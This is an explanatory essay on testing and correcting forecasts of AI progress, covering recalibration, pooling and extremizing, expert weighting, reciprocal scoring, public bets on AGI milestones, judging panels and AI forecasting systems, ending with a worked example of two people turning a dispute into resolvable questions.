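Forecasters can also undo the correction if they know about it. Someone who wants readers to see 85%, and knows that the organisers use a factor of 0.6, can say 95%. Organisers can discourage this by scoring and paying forecasters on their original answers.

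### Widening ranges

The same idea works for ranges. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain only half of the outcomes, the ranges are too narrow, and an analyst can work out how much wider they should have been. On a normal curve, half of all outcomes fall within 0.67 standard deviations of the centre and 80% fall within 1.28. The ranges should therefore be wider by a factor of

1.28 / 0.67 = 1.9

The finance chiefs' forecasts of share prices can be used to test this method. Their hit rate of 36.3% implies that their 80% ranges should have been 2.7 times as wide, or about 39 percentage points on average. That is close to the 42.2 points that Ben-David and colleagues calculated from actual returns.

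For dates, it makes sense to widen the range on a log scale, where two years is as far from four as four is from eight. Suppose a forecaster says AGI is two to eight years away. On a log scale, the middle of that range is four years, and each end is a factor of 2 from it. Widening by 1.9 turns that factor into 2^1.9 = 3.7, so the new range is about 1 to 15 years. Widening on an ordinary scale would give a range from −0.7 to 10.7 years, which starts in the past.

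The widening factor is very uncertain when estimated from only a few questions. If five out of ten ranges contained the outcome, the forecaster's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. At 19%, the ranges should be more than five times as wide, while at 81% they are already wide enough. With 50 out of 100, the factor would be between about 1.5 and 2.5.

Widening the ranges also doesn't correct directional error, and it can hide it. Suppose a forecaster's ranges are the right width, but they always expect AI to progress more slowly than it does, so the typical outcome falls at the fast end of the range. Half the outcomes will lie outside the ranges, just as they would for someone whose ranges are centred correctly but too narrow. Widening the ranges by a factor of 1.9 would raise the hit rate to 88%, which looks like success, but nearly all the remaining misses would still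 be on the fast side.

Analysts should therefore count the misses on each side separately. For a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges, about 10% of outcomes fall below the range and about 10% above it. For probabilities, multiplying the log-odds by *b* can't fix a directional error either, because it leaves a 50% forecast unchanged. The analyst also has to add a constant to the log-odds, which moves every forecast in the same direction.

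### Political scientists on American democracy

One example of recalibration comes from a politically contested field, the study of threats to American democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, regularly asks political scientists how likely such threats are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, the political scientist Andrew Little compared their answers with what happened for 69 events that would be clearly bad for democracy, such as election disputes that lead to more than ten deaths. An average of 254 experts gave a forecast for each event.

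The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but 22% of the events happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%. When an individual forecast was above 90%, the event happened only 61% of the time.

Experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy overestimated the threats most, and their forecasts were only slightly better than giving every event a 50% chance. Specialists in American politics did best but still overestimated the threats by almost 20 percentage points. Little fitted a curve that converts the experts' median forecast into the rate at which such events had happened, which avoids a potentially long argument about whether political bias explains the pattern.

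| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 |
| Median of all experts, adjusted | 0.10 |

The adjustment hardly changed very high medians but lowered middling ones sharply, rather than pulling every forecast towards 50%. It lowered the probability that President Trump would create a board to review generals from 70% to 41%, and the probability that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 from 50% to 14%. Multiplying the log-odds by about 1.7 and then subtracting 1.8 reproduces this pattern, and would turn 95% into 96%. The experts' medians were therefore too high and, once that error is corrected, also too close to 50%. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did.

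The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests. Little doesn't describe testing the curve on events he hadn't used to fit it, and 69 events from one country's politics are few and related to each other. Nearly all of Bright Line Watch's questions were also about bad news, with only nine about neutral or positive events, so Little couldn't tell whether experts were pessimistic about democracy or just overestimated the chance of dramatic events. An AI survey would have the same problem if all its questions were about whether AI would reach some new level of capability.

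Bright Line Watch still uses the method. In its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the adjusted forecast was a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede after the November 2026 elections. Metaculus forecasters gave 17%, and three AI forecasting systems gave between 26% and 42%. The group also asked how likely such attempts were to succeed if made. It suspects that the experts were too pessimistic here too, but it left those answers unadjusted because it had no past data of that kind.

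Every such adjustment assumes that experts will keep making the same mistake. If a new government behaves very differently from earlier ones, pessimism that was excessive in 2022 might be about right in 2026. Someone who shifts every AI forecast towards faster progress because experts underestimated progress from 2022 to 2026 makes the same assumption, and would be wrong if progress slowed.

### Combining forecasters

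Pooling many people's forecasts is the simplest correction, and it needs no track record. In the XPT, the median was much more accurate than the typical participant. For the Brier score, averaging has a guaranteed benefit:

penalty of the average forecast = average penalty − variance of the forecasts

If two people give an event 40% and 80% and it happens, their penalties are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. Their average forecast, 60%, has a penalty of 0.16. The gain comes from disagreement, so it is small when everyone makes similar errors. For the Olympiad, averaging the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% gives a penalty of 0.894, while their separate penalties average 0.895.

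The average of several forecasts can also be too cautious. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin that could have any bias, with every bias equally likely. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, so each should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. That is also the right combined forecast if they saw the same flip. But if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice in two flips, and Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4. The average is still 2/3, which is too low because it doesn't account for each forecaster having seen a flip the other didn't.

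Researchers therefore often push a pooled forecast away from 50% by using a factor *b* above 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give another justification in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Someone who thinks an event is almost certain has little room to err upwards and a lot of room to err downwards, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem. Han and Budescu describe a geopolitical tournament with more than 2,000 forecasters in which pushing the pooled forecasts away from 50% made them more accurate. They add that experts' forecasts needed a smaller push than other people's.

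Individual forecasts may therefore need to be made less extreme, while their average needs to be made more extreme. Each forecaster can be overconfident even when the average is less confident than their combined knowledge justifies.

How far to push an averaged forecast away from 50% depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that a small push is more likely to help than to harm, though it can harm. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) identifies cases where an analyst should instead move the average toward 50%. AI forecasters share many of their sources, which is a reason to push very little. Averaging the two groups' log-odds for the Olympiad gives 4.5%. Multiplying the averaged log-odds by 1.5 would have lowered the forecast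 to 1% and raised the log penalty from 4.5 bits to 6.6.

### Weighting experts by their answers

The alternative to weighting all experts equally is to give more weight to those who have shown that they are calibrated. The best-known method is the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model". Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, explain that experts answer the questions that matter and about ten seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers already know or will find out later. For each seed question, an expert typically gives a median, a low figure with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high figure with a 5% chance of being too low.

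Those three figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Ana and Ben, two invented experts, have answered ten seed questions.

| | Below the low figure | Low figure to median | Median to high figure | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
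| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is a p-value, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. Cooke multiplies it by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can get a high weight just by giving enormous ranges. Unless Ben's ranges are vastly more informative than Ana's, her weight will be hundreds of times his, and the combined forecast will be almost entirely hers.

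Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by performance beats weighting them equally. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one. But this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours performance weights.

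It is fairer to set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the others. Lin and Cheng left out one question at a time in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), and performance weighting no longer clearly outperformed equal weighting. But this procedure is biased against performance weighting, because leaving out a question that Ben got badly wrong makes the rest of his record look better, so he gets more weight on the question he missed. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies.

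Some of the disagreement is about how to judge the methods. Equal weighting combines everyone's ranges into a wide one that seldom misses the true value. The ranges from performance weighting are narrower but miss somewhat more often on new questions. Cooke's measure scores both calibration and narrowness, so someone who cared only about avoiding misses might prefer equal weights.

LEAP's short-term questions could serve as seed questions for AI forecasts, and it would be reasonable to give the people who did best on them more weight on similar questions. This might have little effect on long-term forecasts. Weighting the XPT's participants by accuracy would have changed their combined estimate of long-term risk very little, because their accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of that risk.

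### Training and feedback

Han and Budescu say that training forecasters to be more accurate has proved difficult and often impractical, though there have been successes. The main one came from the geopolitical tournament in which Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe how they improved forecasts there by training people in probability, having them work in teams, and putting the most accurate people in elite teams. The training took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. Among other things, it taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

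*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, a smaller study by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, tested training aimed at calibration itself. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The authors call the study exploratory, and they had to match similar students statistically to estimate the effect.

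Practice may help too. The political scientists who had completed ten or more Bright Line Watch surveys were more accurate than those who had completed one or two. They may have learned from experience, or the people who kept answering may have been better forecasters from the start.

All of these forecasters predicted events that resolved within months or a few years. AI researchers could practise in the same way by forecasting new models' test scores. This would probably teach them to give wider ranges, but it wouldn't necessarily make their forecasts of AGI more accurate.

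## Testing forecasts whose outcome is far off or disputed

A forecast of AGI by 2060 may stay unsettled for decades, and even then the two sides may disagree about whether it came true. There are several ways to test such a forecast sooner, but all of them replace the original question with one that is easier to settle. Their value depends on how closely the two questions are linked.

### Trusting whoever does best in the short run

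One way to judge forecasts about the distant future is to score everyone on questions that resolve within a few years, then trust the long-range forecasts of whoever did best. The XPT is the main test of this method. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not have shown whether to expect high or low risk.

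This lack of correlation doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over the long run. The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risk, because nobody can measure their long-run accuracy yet. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 21%. The two forecasters with the worst short-run accuracy say 1% and 41%, and the two with the best say 16% and 26%. Both pairs average 21%, so short-run accuracy and belief are uncorrelated, even though the better forecasters are much closer to the right estimate.

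The XPT was also poorly suited to detecting a link. Its participants were all experts or proven forecasters, so they differed less in skill than people in general do. With 169 participants, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected, and with only 38 questions, luck makes any link harder to detect. Many of those questions were about subjects other than AI, such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and the long-run estimates were of danger, not of when AGI would arrive. Forecasters' records on AI questions alone might be better evidence of how accurate their AGI dates are. The tournament's 2030 questions will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight.

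A good record of forecasting AI may not cover everything that affects a timeline. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would develop into agents, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. But he also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, and was mostly wrong about both. If the date of AGI comes to depend on whether governments slow AI down, or on whether a conflict over Taiwan interrupts the supply of chips, skill at extrapolating test scores will be less useful for predicting it.

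### Cruxes and conditional questions

People can also say in advance how a nearer event would change their forecasts. Suppose Ines, an AI researcher, gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, and Victor, a sceptic, gives it 10%. Let X be the event that AI agents match human researchers at discovering new training techniques by the end of 2028.

| | Chance of X | AGI by 2035 if X | AGI by 2035 if not X | AGI by 2035 overall |
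|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70% | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| Victor | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

The last column has to follow from the others:

P(AGI) = P(X) × P(AGI if X) + P(not X) × P(AGI if not X)

For Ines this gives 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%. If someone's answers don't fit together like this, others can point out the contradiction without waiting for 2028.

The log score measures how much each of them would learn from X. Ines's expected penalty on the AGI question is 0.97 bits now and would average 0.81 bits once she knew whether X had happened. She would therefore learn 16% as much from X as from being told the answer. Victor's expected penalty would fall from 0.47 bits to 0.41, or by 14%.

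Real cruxes tend to be weaker. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that at least half of each group had a question at least 5–10% as informative as knowing the answer. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some crux event at 20%. The sceptic's risk estimate would rise to 3.4% if the event happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

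The gap between Ines and Victor would shrink from 50 percentage points to 45 if X happened and to 20 if it didn't. X works fairly well as a test because they disagree about how likely it is. If two people expect the same things over the next two years and disagree only about what happens afterwards, no near-term event will favour either of them.

A bystander can learn more from X than Ines or Victor can. Someone who finds them equally credible starts at 35%, halfway between their forecasts. If X happens, the bystander should move to 65%. Ines gave X 3.5 times the probability Victor did, so she now deserves more trust. If X doesn't happen, the bystander should drop to about 10%.

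Conditional forecasts are hard to score because X will either happen or not, so only the forecast for that case can be tested. If X doesn't happen, nobody can check what a forecaster said about AGI after X, which gives the forecaster little reason to think hard about it.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for statements about causes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of covid-19 mask mandates. A forecaster who is certain that a mandate would save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, AGI by 2035 could be more likely if the United States orders a pause in AI training than if it doesn't, because the government would be more likely to order one when AGI looked close. That forecast would be useful for updating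 a timeline but would badly mislead anyone judging whether a pause works.

### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for an outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer they get. If everyone believes the other group is trying to be right, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one.

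Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 with ten questions on topics such as covid cases, the weather and oil prices, which all resolved within the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score, the second competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both groups did better than the third. When the researchers scored whole ranges, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

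Their other study used questions that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 covid policies would save. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

Forecasters who agree in this way can still be wrong. Their median predictions for US covid deaths were 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. The forecasters also rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders they studied were often less strict.

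The main danger is that the method rewards conformity. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, or all do no work and say zero. In either case, none of them would gain by changing their own answer. The researchers show that one forecaster who is known to work hard can be enough to rule out the lazy answer.

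But hard work doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who privately thought the chance was 30% but could guess the superforecasters' figure would have earned the most by repeating it, even though 30% was the more accurate forecast.

Private knowledge creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use it. But if an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased model, the other team can't learn what the employee knows by searching, so the employee can expect a better score by ignoring it.

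Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the covid study, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Organisers who use the method for timelines should therefore also ask people what they believe, and publish the two figures separately. Otherwise readers may mistake a prediction of opinion for a probability, as happened with LEAP's question about rapid progress.

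### Public bets

A bet makes exaggeration expensive. Someone who stakes *a* to win *b* should expect to make money only if their chance of winning is above *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought extremely dangerous AI could be only a few years away. They listed seven milestones, including high scores on the MMLU and MATH tests, Olympiad gold and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher. Their bet was that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour.

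In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books. Brundage bet that it would, and Marcus bet that it would not.

The largest of the three bets, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), is about economic growth. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if this hasn't happened by the end of 2033.

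| Bet | Side expecting fast progress stakes | Other side stakes | Fast side breaks even at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven milestones, 2030 version | $3 for every $1 | $1 | 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded in 2023 |
| Ten tasks | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | Open until the end of 2027 |
| 15% growth | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | Open until early 2034 at the latest |

Barnett later wrote that the bet was bad even for someone with long timelines, because anyone familiar with the tests could have seen how poor the predictions were. But losing didn't refute his doubts about AGI. Soon after offering the bet, he had argued that there was a huge gap between doing well on a handful of tests and transforming the economy.

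The odds are also an imperfect guide to people's beliefs. The post that Barnett and Besiroglu were answering had put the chance of its scenario above 30%, and a reader could agree with that estimate and still refuse a bet that required 75%. Marcus and Brundage have each promised to donate their stake whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charities. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

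Long bets have a further problem if the money is locked up. Suppose someone has to set aside $3,000 for eight years for the chance to win $1,000. If they win, they have $4,000, but the same $3,000 would have grown to about $4,430 if invested at 5% a year, so even someone certain of winning should refuse. The growth bet avoids this by letting everyone keep their money until the end and adjusting the stakes for inflation, but the winners have to rely on the losers' honour to get paid.

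A transformed economy distorts the odds in a way that inflation adjustment can't fix. Let *v* be the value to a bettor of a dollar won in a world of explosive growth, compared with a dollar in an ordinary one. At odds of 4 to 1, the side expecting fast growth breaks even at

*p* = 1 / (1 + 4*v*)

If a dollar won is worth as much as a dollar staked, the break-even probability is 20%. If everyone will be so rich that an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, it rises to 50%. For someone who expects to lose their job to AI and need the money twice as badly, it falls to 11%. People with the same beliefs about growth could therefore disagree about whether to take the bet.

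Winnings are worth nothing to someone who has died in a catastrophe, so when the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that the world wouldn't end by 1 January 2030, Caplan paid in advance. Yudkowsky has to pay him if the world hasn't ended by then. A bet like this amounts to a loan. Suppose a sceptic hands over $100 now and gets $200 back in nine years if all is well. A believer who can borrow $100 from a bank at 5% would owe only about $155 after nine years, and would prefer the bank no matter how likely they thought the world was to end.

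Shorter bets avoid most of these problems. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to replace their long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

### Letting a judge decide

Unlike a bet about economic growth, a forecast about whether AGI will exist can't be settled with official statistics. One solution is to let named people decide, as the XPT did by asking whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That makes the question easy to settle, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom as well as AI. He might use a stricter definition of AGI than they do, or never comment on whether it exists. The gap between the experts' 9% and the superforecasters' 1% may partly reflect different opinions about him.

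Marcus and Brundage agreed on a panel of judges and gave it broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They are supposed to consider whether AI could do a task at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. The suggested guideline is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This prevents Marcus from winning just because no company tried to write a screenplay with AI, but it also means the judges may have to rule on something nobody has seen an AI do.

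The two have already had to clarify their terms. They added that AI-written obituaries should match the length and quality of those in the New York Times. After a mathematician raised concerns about the task of converting proofs into a checkable form, they limited which proofs count and suggested a test of 20 papers. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that figure partly reflects their guesses about how strict the judges will be.

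Unreliable judges make two sides look closer together than they are. Suppose a panel would recognise real AGI 80% of the time, and would wrongly announce it 5% of the time when it hadn't arrived. Ines, who gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, should give a "yes" verdict a 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50% chance. Victor, who gives AGI a 10% chance, should give a "yes" verdict 12.5%. Their forecasts of the verdict are 37.5 points apart, while their forecasts of AGI itself are 50 points apart.

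Choosing the judges early helps, because people can object before they know whom a judge will favour. The growth bet leaves its arbiter to be chosen later, but this is less risky because the arbiter is needed only if the official figures are unclear. For AGI, the judges will decide the whole outcome. They could practise on existing systems, so that both sides see how they interpret the rules while the rules can still be changed.

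### AI forecasters as a third party

AI systems have become good enough at forecasting to serve as a third opinion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

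A direct contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Humans still took the top four individual places in the 2026 contest.

These tests measure skill at short-range questions. Metaculus chose 297 questions for the spring 2026 round, all about events that would resolve between January and May. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on that test did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. There is no reliable price to copy for AGI in 2035, because long-term markets have the same problems as long-term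 bets.

AI forecasters also seem to be weaker on the conditional questions that would be most useful here. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

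The institute is now studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure the decision's effects. Nobody can replay the real world this way, but researchers may learn from the game how much accuracy falls when a question is about causes.

Forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one in September. AI forecasters learn from human writing, so they may share the caution that made superforecasters underestimate AI before.

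People in a dispute can also reject a forecasting system's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. Scott Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, concluded that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He may well be right, but nobody can check in time to settle the argument.

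Their low price is a more dependable advantage. One system took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether colds would become half as common by 2040. At that price, Ines and Victor could put every question they disagree about to several systems each month. They could also check whether the answers are consistent with the formula for conditional forecasts.

### A dispute turned into questions

Ines said that AGI was coming soon, and Victor said that it was hype. They have now agreed on these questions. The percentages for the January 2029 survey are their predictions of the panel's answers, and the other percentages are their probabilities of "yes".

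| Question | Who or what settles it | Ines | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2027, will METR report that an AI model can complete 40-hour software tasks with 80% success? | METR's published figure | 60% | 25% |
| By 31 December 2028, will AI agents without human help match the human result on at least three of five training techniques published after the agents' training data ends? (X) | A testing group that both have named | 70% | 20% |
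| In January 2029, what median chance of AGI by 2035 will 40 superforecasters give? | A survey | 40% | 15% |
| By the end of 2031, will US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rise at least 6% above its previous peak within a year? | Official US statistics | 25% | 4% |
| By 31 December 2035, will AGI be on sale? | Five judges, by majority | 60% | 10% |
| The same, if X happens | Five judges, by majority | 75% | 30% |
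| The same, if X doesn't happen | Five judges, by majority | 25% | 5% |

For AGI, Ines and Victor adapt LEAP's definition by testing the system in only 20 desk occupations. They each name two judges now, and those four choose a fifth. After the deadline, the judges will draw the occupations by lot, so no company can prepare for those 20 alone. They will then compare work by people and AI without knowing which is which. After a trial run on current systems, Ines and Victor both trust the panel enough to use their own probabilities of AGI as their forecasts that the panel will say it has arrived.

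They also decide to cancel the question about METR's figure if METR stops publishing it. The AGI question stands even if a government halts AI development, so both have to allow for a halt in their forecasts.

They place one bet, on X, at a price halfway between their probabilities. Ines stakes $450 and Victor stakes $550. Each expects to gain $250: 0.7 × $550 − 0.3 × $450 for Ines, and 0.8 × $450 − 0.2 × $550 for Victor. The bet pays out in early 2029, soon enough that interest matters little.

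Suppose X doesn't happen. Ines pays Victor, and her Brier penalty is 0.49 compared with his 0.04. She had given this result a 30% chance, so it doesn't prove she is a bad forecaster. But she had said it would lower her forecast for AGI by 2035 to 25%. If she still says 60% in 2029, Victor can ask what else has happened to justify it.

If X does happen and Victor stays at 10% instead of moving to 30%, he should also explain why. They would still be 45 points apart, and the question about economic output would then help show why. If AI can do research but output grows at its usual rate until 2031, Victor may have been wrong about what AI can do but right that businesses would adopt it slowly.
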